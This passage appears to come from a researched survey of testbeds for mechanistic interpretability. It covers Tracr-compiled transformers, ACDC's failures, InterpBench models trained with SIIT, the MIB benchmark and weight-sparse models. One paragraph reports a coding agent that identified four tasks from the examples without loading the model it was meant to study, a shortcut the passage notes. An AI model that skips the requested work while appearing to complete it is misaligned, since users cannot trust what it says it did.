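ACDC recovered both circuits exactly with zero ablation but seemed to fail badly with patching. This was worrying because Conmy and colleagues prefer patching for ordinary models, arguing that zeros can push activations far from their normal values.

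Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the points they measured, so ACDC's score of 0.200 does not mean that it ranked edges worse than chance would. A method would score exactly 0.2 if it found three of the 15 true edges with no wrong ones, and found no more at any threshold short of keeping every edge.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the low scores to the reference circuits. The head in the fraction program uses position information, so the reference circuit included the edge that carries it from the input to the head. But position information is the same in every input. When ACDC patches this edge, it replaces the information with an identical copy, the output stays the same, and the algorithm deletes the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge has to stay. The reference circuits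 contained the edges that zero ablation requires, so the patching runs lost points for leaving some of them out.

Miller and colleagues then scored the patching runs against the edges that matter under patching. They also changed the two pruning methods to remove edges instead of whole nodes. All three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

A compiled model has a known program and known weights, but it may not have a unique circuit. Whether the position edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, and the choice of ablation determines this even if the researcher never thinks about it. If a benchmark derives its reference circuits with one kind of ablation and runs the tools with another, it will wrongly count some of the tools' results as errors.

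Conmy and colleagues found a more serious failure in a model that they wrote by hand, without a compiler. It has one layer, and its MLP computes the OR of two heads' outputs, $x$ and $y$, as

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$$

Both heads output 1, so the answer is 1. If ACDC zeroes $x$ first, the answer is still $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(0)=1$, so ACDC discards that edge. Zeroing $y$ as well gives $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1)=0$, so ACDC keeps the second edge. The circuit it returns has one input, and which one depends on the order of testing. This circuit suggests that switching off its input would change the output, but in the full model the other input keeps the output at 1. HISP found neither input, because the ReLU receives −1 and its slope there is zero. Subnetwork Probing found one input along with several irrelevant parts.

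Later methods have done very well on compiled models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges by gradient descent, recovered the fraction and reversal circuits perfectly. All three methods in the matched comparison also did this, so these two circuits can no longer be used to distinguish good methods from mediocre ones. Edge Pruning's advantage over earlier methods appeared on more complex tasks.

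*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect area of 1.0 on four compiled programs: the same two, plus two that do different kinds of sorting. Its method trains an SAE on the outputs of attention heads, using examples that do and don't trigger a behaviour. It then selects the heads with the most features that appear only in the examples that trigger the behaviour.

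A compiled model does only one thing, so no input switches its circuit off. The researchers instead made examples with the circuit off by editing activations directly. They checked the weight matrix behind each of a head's query, key and value vectors (the first two determine where the head attends, and the third what it copies). If the matrix had any nonzero entries, they set the vector to zero, and if it was all zeros, they added random noise to the vector. This put the known answer into the data, so the SAE only had to detect it. The researchers call this a relatively simple task, and it provides very little evidence about whether the method would find an unknown circuit.

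Researchers can also use built-in circuits to check their tests for circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it has any unnecessary parts. Of six circuits from the literature, those hard-coded into their models met these criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Without the hard-coded circuits, it would be hard to tell whether the tests were too strict for any circuit to pass.

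### Getting enough programs

A handful of toy programs makes a limited benchmark, and writing more of them in RASP is awkward. Programs can be generated at random, but these tend to be hard to decipher and unlike any algorithm a person would want. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried using language models to write the programs.

The researchers chose 121 small algorithms, such as replacing each element of a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 49 of them, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand. They then put 20 of the programs into a prompt as examples and tested several models on the remaining 101, allowing five attempts at each. A program counted as correct if it gave the right outputs on 1,000 inputs and compiled into a transformer that did the same.

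A later version of GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of the 101 algorithms (56%), and Claude 3 Opus solved 46%. GPT-4 Turbo got 96% right when it wrote the same algorithms in Python, so the obstacle was the unfamiliar language rather than the algorithms. Its successes in RASP were mostly on the easy programs, and weighting each program by its number of RASP operations lowered its score to 0.29 out of 1. Both models are from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the difficulty to fade as models improved.

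Most of the resulting programs use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

Researchers have also used the collection to build more realistic testbeds. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a more ordinary transformer to follow each of 30 programs from the collection, using the method of Gupta and colleagues. Only eight programs were usable, because one took too long to compile and in 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs.

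### Squeezing the residual stream

Ordinary models probably do not reserve a separate subspace for every variable. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled models more realistic in this respect by compressing the residual stream from $D$ dimensions to a smaller number, $d$. They used a single matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Everything a layer writes passes through $W$ into the smaller space, and everything a layer reads passes back out through $W^{\mathsf T}$. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only $W$, to minimise

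$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(x)+\sum_i \big\|h_i(x)-\hat h_i(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises any difference between layer $i$'s output in the original model, $h_i$, and its output in the compressed model, $\hat h_i$.

Each variable's direction in the smaller space is now a row of $W$. If only variable $i$ is present, with value 1, a layer that reads variable $j$ gets the dot product $w_i\cdot w_j$. This is zero when the two directions are at right angles, but a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. Training therefore has to drop some variables or let some of them interfere.

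The fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14, and got worse below that. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions and found that the three most important variables (the input dimension for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had dimensions to themselves. The dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, since the task doesn't require telling those tokens apart. The position variables were in superposition, which causes little interference because only one of them is active at a time.

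`is_x` also overlapped somewhat with the input dimension for "x". Lindner and colleagues say this is because the two carry nearly the same information, a situation common in multi-step algorithms that earlier studies of superposition had not covered. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones in this way.

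This is a mild form of superposition because $W$ affects only what passes through the residual stream, and the neurons inside the MLPs keep the functions the compiler gave them. Even so, it damaged the reference answer in a second model, which sorts a list of distinct numbers.

For each number, the sorting program counts how many numbers in the list are no larger, which gives its place in the sorted list. An attention head can only average, so Tracr includes the starting token in the average. If $w$ numbers are no larger, the starting token's weight is $1/(1+w)$, and an MLP recovers $w$ from this weight. The compiled model stores the target position as a one-hot vector, and a second head moves each number into place.

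After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The difference came from the target position, which the compressed model seemed to store as a single number instead of a one-hot vector. Training had altered the mechanism even though it could change only one matrix and the loss penalised such changes. The program no longer described the model exactly, and Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for building compression into the compiler.

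### What a pass or a failure is worth

The main criticism of compiled models is that they are too easy a test. Each variable has its own labelled coordinates, so a person can follow the computation by looking at the activations, without any tool. Most of the weights are zero, none were learned through training, and the tasks are tiny. Lindner and colleagues make most of these points themselves. They also note that the coordinates would be simple to hide by rotating the residual stream, which wouldn't change what the model computes.

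A harder gap to close is that a RASP program produces one definite answer at each position, while a language model produces probabilities, which many of its parts only raise or lower slightly. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC and Subnetwork Probing tended to miss heads in GPT-2 that lower the probability of the correct answer. RASP cannot express such heads, so tests on compiled models could not have revealed this weakness.

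The algorithms in compiled models may be more realistic than the weights. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task and also trained its attention patterns to match those of a RASP program. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy with patterns close to the program's. They report that training on the task alone occasionally produces the RASP solution.

Defenders of testing interpretability tools on compiled models mostly accept that passing proves little, and they rely on what a failure would show. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, which makes compiled models suitable for testing methods but not for developing them.

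This seems right for most methods, but it isn't safe to assume for all of them. In the reversal model, the head that moves the tokens into reverse order puts almost all its weight on one position, whose score is about 50 to 100 points higher than the alternatives. A small change in the scores therefore has almost no effect on the weights, so any method based on gradients will rate the position information that this head uses as unimportant. Yet zeroing that information would make the head attend to the wrong places and ruin the answer. In a trained head with less extreme scores, the same method would have larger gradients to measure. Lindner and colleagues allow for this, saying that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack.

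A failure on a compiled model is therefore a reason to look for the cause. Miller and colleagues could explain ACDC's low score by reading a three-line program and asking what information one edge carried. The same mismatch would be much harder to spot in a dense model. The reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used for one GPT-2 task has 1,041 edges, and they warn that such hand-derived circuits probably include some edges that don't belong and omit some that do.

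## Models trained to follow a known circuit

Semi-synthetic models combine a known circuit with trained weights. Researchers build them by training the network on interchange interventions, which swap internal values and are also used to check explanations after training.

### Training on swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced the method, interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher writes a small program, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and draws pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. The program runs on the base, except that one variable $V$ takes the value it has on the source. The network does the same with the part assigned to $V$, and training pushes its answer towards the program's:

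$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(P_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\;N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the program, $N$ is the network, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network assigned to $V$.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network for logical AND, which should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1. The program copies $x_1$ into $V_1$ and $x_2$ into $V_2$, then checks whether both are 1. The network has two hidden units, one for each variable:

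$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1+h_2-1$ is above zero, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first variable changes $V_1$ to 1 in the program. $V_2$ is already 1, so the program answers "true". In the network, the same swap changes $h_1$ to 0.45 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.5. $h_1+h_2-1$ is then −0.05, so the network answers "false".

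The network fails because each unit also picks up a small amount from the other unit's input. On (1, 1), it gets over the threshold only because of these extra contributions of 0.05 per unit. The network agrees with the program on 26 of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable), or 81.25%. After one training step on a failed swap, it agrees on all 32. The two large weights have risen to about 0.50 and 0.55, and the swap above now gives a total of about 0.13. But the two extra contributions of 0.05 have not changed, which shows that a network can pass every swap while its parts still carry a little more than their assigned variables.

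A loss of exactly zero guarantees that the program predicts the network's answer under every such swap. Geiger and colleagues wanted to build better models rather than testbeds. They compared IIT with multi-task training and data augmentation on three tasks: reading a grid of digits, following navigation commands, and judging how two sentences relate. IIT was better both at generalising and at making the network follow the program.

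### Keeping the other parts out

IIT swaps only the parts of the network with an assigned variable, so the other parts can affect the answer unnoticed, as in the earlier $3x+2$ example. Gupta and colleagues fix this in strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which has three loss terms. The fraction program from the previous section shows what each term requires. Suppose the base is x, a, c, x and the source is a, x, x, a, so `is_x` on the source is 0, 1, 1, 0.

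| Part swapped | Output the network should give | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Behaviour |
| First layer's MLP, which holds `is_x` | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | Interchange |
| A head outside the circuit | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Strictness |

The strictness term is the new one. If $U$ is a part with no variable assigned to it and $y_b$ is the right answer on the base, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\;N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

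The compiled version of each program supplies the circuit. Each MLP in the compiled model corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. Compiled models usually have only one or two heads per layer, so Gupta and colleagues give the new networks up to four, which leaves some heads outside the circuit.

The terms can conflict. In a sweep over four tasks, too little weight on strictness let parts of the network outside the circuit affect the answer, and too much made the network follow the program less closely. Results also varied a lot between random seeds on some tasks. Training one of the main models usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

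### The InterpBench models

InterpBench, as revised in October 2025, contains 86 of these models. Compiled programs are the basis for 85 of them. GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs, and the other 59 come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models, along with one for a language task, in their main evaluation. The 16 tasks include computing the running fraction of "x" tokens, flagging spam keywords, removing consecutive duplicates, and reversing every word except those on a list. Many of the models added later perform even simpler tasks, such as squaring each number or checking whether it is prime.

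In the language task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "Ann and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with "Ann". Researchers had already worked out a circuit for this in GPT-2 small by hand, and Gupta and colleagues trained a six-layer model to follow a simplified version with three steps. The first step finds the position of a name that occurs twice, the second passes that name on to be suppressed, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. Each step is assigned to a whole layer, so this reference answer is much coarser than one that identifies individual heads.

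### Checking that the network uses the circuit

Gupta and colleagues checked the 16 main models and the IOI model by swapping one node (a head or an MLP) at a time and counting how often the answer changed. In every model, at least half of the nodes outside the circuit had no effect. The outside node with the largest effect, in the fraction model, changed the answer 9% of the time. In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any circuit node changed the answer essentially every time. Models trained without the strictness term did much worse, with several outside nodes clearly affecting the answer.

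A harder test replaces all the outside nodes at once with their average activations. If those nodes were constant, this would change nothing. But accuracy fell below 75% in five of the 16 models and stayed above 90% in only seven. The model for the identity function, which only has to copy its input, dropped to 63%. The fraction model dropped to zero when an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the original. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is very large for a number between 0 and 1, it reached only 84%.

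Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing many activations together can push a network into states it never normally enters. That may be part of the explanation, but the training also swapped only one node outside the circuit at a time. Several outside nodes could therefore each have an effect too small to matter alone, or one could take over when another was disturbed. For the 69 models added later, they closed this gap by swapping a random half of the outside nodes together.

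Some evidence suggests that this worked. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took ten of the later models and replaced everything outside the circuit with values from other inputs. The circuits still gave the full model's answer between 97.3% and 100% of the time. This isn't quite the same test as replacing those values with averages, but the later models look like the safer testbeds.

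The models appear to follow their circuits less closely when nodes outside the circuit are set to zero. In one of the main models, which compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical outside node changed the answer 75% of the time. The strictness term still lets outside nodes add constants that the network needs. Whether such a node belongs in the circuit depends on the choice of ablation, as with the position information in the compiled models.

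The reference edges are less certain than the reference nodes. SIIT controls which heads and MLPs may affect the answer, but not which connections they use. When Geng and colleagues kept only the listed edges of one circuit, they found this could cut off contributions the network relied on. To be sure of reproducing the circuit, they kept every outgoing connection of every circuit node, which raised the number of edges from 30 to 587. Most of the extra edges may do nothing, but a tool scored against the original list would lose points for returning a useful one.

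### Ranking the circuit-discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. Three were ACDC and two versions of Subnetwork Probing, one that masks nodes and one that masks edges. The tests on compiled models also used ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. The fourth method, edge attribution patching (EAP), applies attribution patching to connections, using the slope of the metric at the original input. The fifth, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages that slope over several points between the altered input and the original.

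The OR function from the previous section, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, shows why averaging can help. When $x$ and $y$ are both 1, the slope is zero, so EAP gives both inputs a score of zero. EAP-IG averages the slope as both inputs move together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input gets a score of about 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the change in the output.

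The table compares each method with ACDC by area under the ROC curve for edges. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
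| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and the edge version of Subnetwork Probing score highest and have similar scores. ACDC's lead over the edge version is statistically significant but tiny. The node version of Subnetwork Probing comes next, and some of its deficit is due to the scoring, which counts every edge between two selected nodes as selected. EAP is clearly last.

This differs from the fraction and reversal programs, where a fair comparison produced no ranking. The trained versions are harder. ACDC's edge score was higher on the trained model than on the compiled one in only five cases.

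However, EAP may have come last mainly because of how SIIT trains models. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every swap. EAP relies on the slope at a single point, so it will work poorly on such models, much as it would on a compiled model with extreme attention scores.

Later comparisons also found that EAP-IG performs well. Geng and colleagues used four methods to find circuits of the same size as the reference circuit, then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new inputs. EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% on all ten InterpBench models, and ACDC's averaged between 96.6% and 99.4%. EAP's averaged over 95% on eight models but only 59% and 26% on the other two. On nine of the ten models, EAP-IG's circuits scored slightly higher than the reference circuit.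 The score measures only whether a circuit preserves the model's answers, so a higher score doesn't mean that the circuit describes the mechanism more accurately.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) breaks down the edge errors made by EAP, EAP-IG and a new method called CircuitLasso. On 16 InterpBench cases, between 72% and 81% of each method's errors were true edges it had missed, and the rest were false edges it had added. EAP-IG missed 1.65 edges per case on average. Missing edges are therefore a bigger concern than false ones for someone reading these circuits, although the trained network might not use some of the "missed" edges.

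### A known circuit beside ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) puts a semi-synthetic model next to ordinary language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, mostly score circuits by faithfulness, which they define as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A method's score is the area between 1 and the curve of $f$ across circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so a perfect method would score 0.

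For an ordinary model, nobody knows the best score a circuit could achieve. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained their own IOI model with SIIT, which took 70 hours on one GPU, and measured how well each method ranked its known edges. The table shows some of their results on the IOI task. The first column is the area under the ROC curve, where higher is better, and lower is better in the other two.

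| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging at each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, ablating to averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging at the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
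| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG with averaging at each layer does well throughout, but the other methods' rankings differ between models. Exact patching does best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which score an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, match one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but do badly on both ordinary models. EAP is no longer last, which also suggests that its poor results on InterpBench were partly due to how those models were trained.

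Some of this disagreement has ordinary causes. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Their faithfulness score also replaces activations by patching, which favours methods that search by patching. The known-circuit column comes from a single model, so small differences in it mean little. Still, one would hope for more agreement if faithfulness were a good stand-in for finding the right edges.

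MIB's second track tests tools that look for a particular variable inside a model, but it includes no model with a known answer. One test assumes that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. On Llama-3.1, the best method averaged 54% accuracy, measured by swaps, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. A low score could mean that the tools failed to find the carry or that Llama-3.1 doesn't add this way, and only a testbed with a known answer could show which explanation is right.

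Other researchers have since competed on MIB. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects both helped find circuits.

### Testing the faithfulness score

Researchers can also use a known circuit to test whether faithfulness identifies good circuits. Geng and colleagues took the reference circuits of ten InterpBench models and replaced some edges to make altered versions of the same size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's when they replaced everything outside the circuit. They then checked on new inputs which circuits gave the full model's answers more often, always using values from other inputs as replacements.

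The score sometimes ranked the worse circuit higher, and how often depended on the replacement values. On a model that swaps neighbouring list elements, replacing values with zeros made the score rank an altered circuit above the reference in 72% of comparisons. On average, these altered circuits gave the full model's answer 61 percentage points less often than the reference did. With values from other inputs, this happened in only 1% of comparisons, and the altered circuits matched the full model almost as often as the reference did. SIIT trains models with values from other inputs and never with zeros, so InterpBench models may exaggerate the difference. Even with a perfect search, though, a discovery method that relied on zeroing could choose a much worse circuit on these models.

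A score that tests a circuit by replacing the values outside it can rank a worse circuit above a better one. Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to the replacements, which change the inputs that the circuit's own parts receive. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs of circuits, half from InterpBench and half from ordinary models, by restoring some of the original values outside the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of the pairs.

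### Language-model agents as circuit explainers

Circuit-discovery methods find a circuit's components, but someone still has to work out what each one does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, adapted InterpBench to test this step. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. The researchers traced each component to the program variable it implements, gave it one of five role tags, and wrote a short description. In the fraction model, for example, the first layer's MLP is an "indicator" that detects "x", and a head in the second layer is an "aggregator". The benchmark excludes IOI because a language model might have memorised the published circuit.

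The agent receives the circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it writes code to inspect the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. It can try up to three hypotheses. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

| Model running the agent | Correct role tags | Description quality | Tasks identified | Code that ran |
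|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

An agent that tagged every component as a "mapper" would score 0.44 on the role tags, because 72 of the 163 components are mappers. The descriptions are a better test, and no model got much more than half the credit for them. The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. They made more mistakes when testing those hypotheses, either because the experiment didn't address the hypothesis or because the code failed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only about half of its code ran. Companies have since released stronger models, which may well have fewer of these problems.

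Identifying the task is weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their procedure. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did when both ran on the same language model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 of the tasks. In four, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model it was meant to study.

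The ranking changed on a circuit in an ordinary model. Khan and colleagues ran the three stronger agents on a small sample of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on AgenticInterpBench, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as important because its output correlated with the answer, even though intervening on it had little effect. The benchmark could hardly have caught this mistake, because SIIT trains the parts of InterpBench models outside the circuit to have no effect, and the agent only has to explain the parts inside.

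### Forced circuits and learned ones

One objection to all of these tests is that a network forced to follow a circuit may be unlike one that learned its own. To address this, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks with no circuit imposed. For the fraction task, they compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix. The KL divergence from the ordinary network (zero for identical distributions) was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the compiled one. The SIIT model's low divergence rules out the crudest difference, the compiled model's many zeros, but not much else, because shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy what it computes without changing their distribution.

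Gupta and colleagues' other comparison is more informative. They ran ACDC on each network at a range of thresholds, ablated the nodes it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for SIIT models correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.86 for plain IIT models and 0.57 for compiled models. They consider the difference between SIIT and IIT too small to support a conclusion, but it is in the direction one would expect if stricter training made networks less natural.

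SIIT specifies which part of the network holds which variable, but the network still learns how to encode and compute that variable through gradient descent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses this freedom to train very different networks on the same program, with two to six layers and residual streams from 32 to 2,048 dimensions wide. SIIT-trained models are therefore a fairer test than compiled models for tools that have to cope with learned encodings.

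The arrangement of the parts is much less realistic. AgenticInterpBench's circuits have fewer than two components on average, and each model performs only one task. Circuits in normally trained models are also less clear-cut. When Gupta and colleagues swapped nodes in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, those in the hand-derived circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, and some nodes outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. The first layer's MLP, which is not in the circuit, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. In their own IOI model, every circuit node changed the answer at least 48% of the time, and no outside node did so more than 0.1% of the time.

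A tool that looks for large effects will find the second kind of circuit much more easily. The results of Geng and colleagues are consistent with this. When they compared pairs of circuits returned by discovery methods, using values from other inputs as replacements, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 8.7% of comparisons on InterpBench and 18.0% on ordinary models. The tasks and circuits also differ, so forcing the circuit doesn't explain the whole gap, but good results on InterpBench probably overstate how well the same tools work elsewhere.

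Like the defenders of compiled models, Gupta and colleagues expect methods that fail on their models to fail on large ones too, even if success does not carry over. EAP may be an exception because of their models' small gradients. The inference is safer for methods that intervene directly, such as ACDC.

Gupta and colleagues also propose making the models more realistic by training each one to implement many circuits, and by assigning variables to directions within a layer instead of to whole heads. These changes could produce superposition and make the models useful for testing SAEs. They would not reproduce the redundancy of ordinary networks, such as the backup heads in Llama-3-8B's addition circuit, because the strictness term is meant to stop parts outside the circuit from contributing to the output.

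## Transformers trained with most weights at zero

Unlike SIIT, weight-sparse training limits only the number of connections in a network, and gradient descent determines how they are used. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained the best-known models of this kind and released them in November 2025, along with the circuits they had found in them by pruning. Those circuits can serve as reference answers only if pruning finds what the models actually use, which a replication has since tested.

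### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are ordinary transformers in most respects, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, or channels. They are trained with an ordinary optimiser, but after each step the training code sets all but a fixed fraction of the entries in each weight matrix to zero, keeping those with the largest absolute values. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

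A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again. The optimiser still computes an update for it at the next step, and if the update is larger than the smallest remaining nonzero weight, that weight is set to zero instead. Training starts with all the weights in use and steadily lowers the fraction in use over the first half of the run, which makes optimisation considerably easier.

With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many of them. Gao and colleagues also let only the largest quarter of the activations pass through at several points in each layer. They added a dense table of the likely next tokens for each token, which contributes directly to the output scores, so the sparse weights do not have to memorise common pairs.

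Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

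### Pruning to a circuit

Gao and colleagues looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to continue with `.add` if a variable defined earlier holds a set, or `+=` if it holds a string.

The nodes in these transformers are much smaller than the heads and MLPs of the earlier testbeds. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

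Gao and colleagues prune with a learned mask, which holds switched-off nodes at their average activation over the training data. The method adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+c\,k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $c$ sets the cost of each. An on/off switch has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token position. The resulting circuit describes the whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt.

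The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. To reach it with as few nodes as possible, Gao and colleagues ran the pruning 256 times for each model and task, tuning the settings as they went. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's output scores after pruning, and say they are unsure whether this is principled.

At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Part of this gap comes from counting edges rather than nodes. If a circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that take input from them, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model has only those whose weights are still nonzero after training. A later replication avoided this problem by counting nodes, and still found smaller circuits in sparse models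 on most of its tasks.

### The string-closing circuit

Gao and colleagues worked out three of the circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest one closes strings. A string argument in Python opens with the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to close it with `")` or `')`. The circuit does this in four steps:

1. The embedding marks the two opening tokens in different residual channels.
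2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those channels and write to two more. One of the new channels, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of opening quote. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the position where the detector is high, which is the opening quote.
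4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last position. A positive value favours `")` and a negative value favours `')`.

With the activations rounded to whole numbers, the two channels hold:

| Token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type classifier (value) |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

If the opening quote gets an attention score 5 points higher than each of 20 other tokens, its attention weight is $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or about 0.88. The head then outputs about 0.88 for a double quote and −0.88 for a single one.

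The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), it still performs the task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails when these edges are deleted. Gao and colleagues also tested their descriptions of the nodes by manually patching activations. One node keeps the same meaning across all the training data: it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was so clear, and not all the others are as clear.

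This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but most of it comes from ablation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, instead of with one fixed average. In early experiments they found the test much harder to pass, which suggests that the nodes outside a circuit are not entirely irrelevant.

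They chose averages over the patching used in many other studies because patching can miss part of a circuit. In the task with sets and strings, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching from one to the other leaves the name unchanged and misses the part of the circuit that copies it. The same problem made ACDC drop the position edge in the compiled models.

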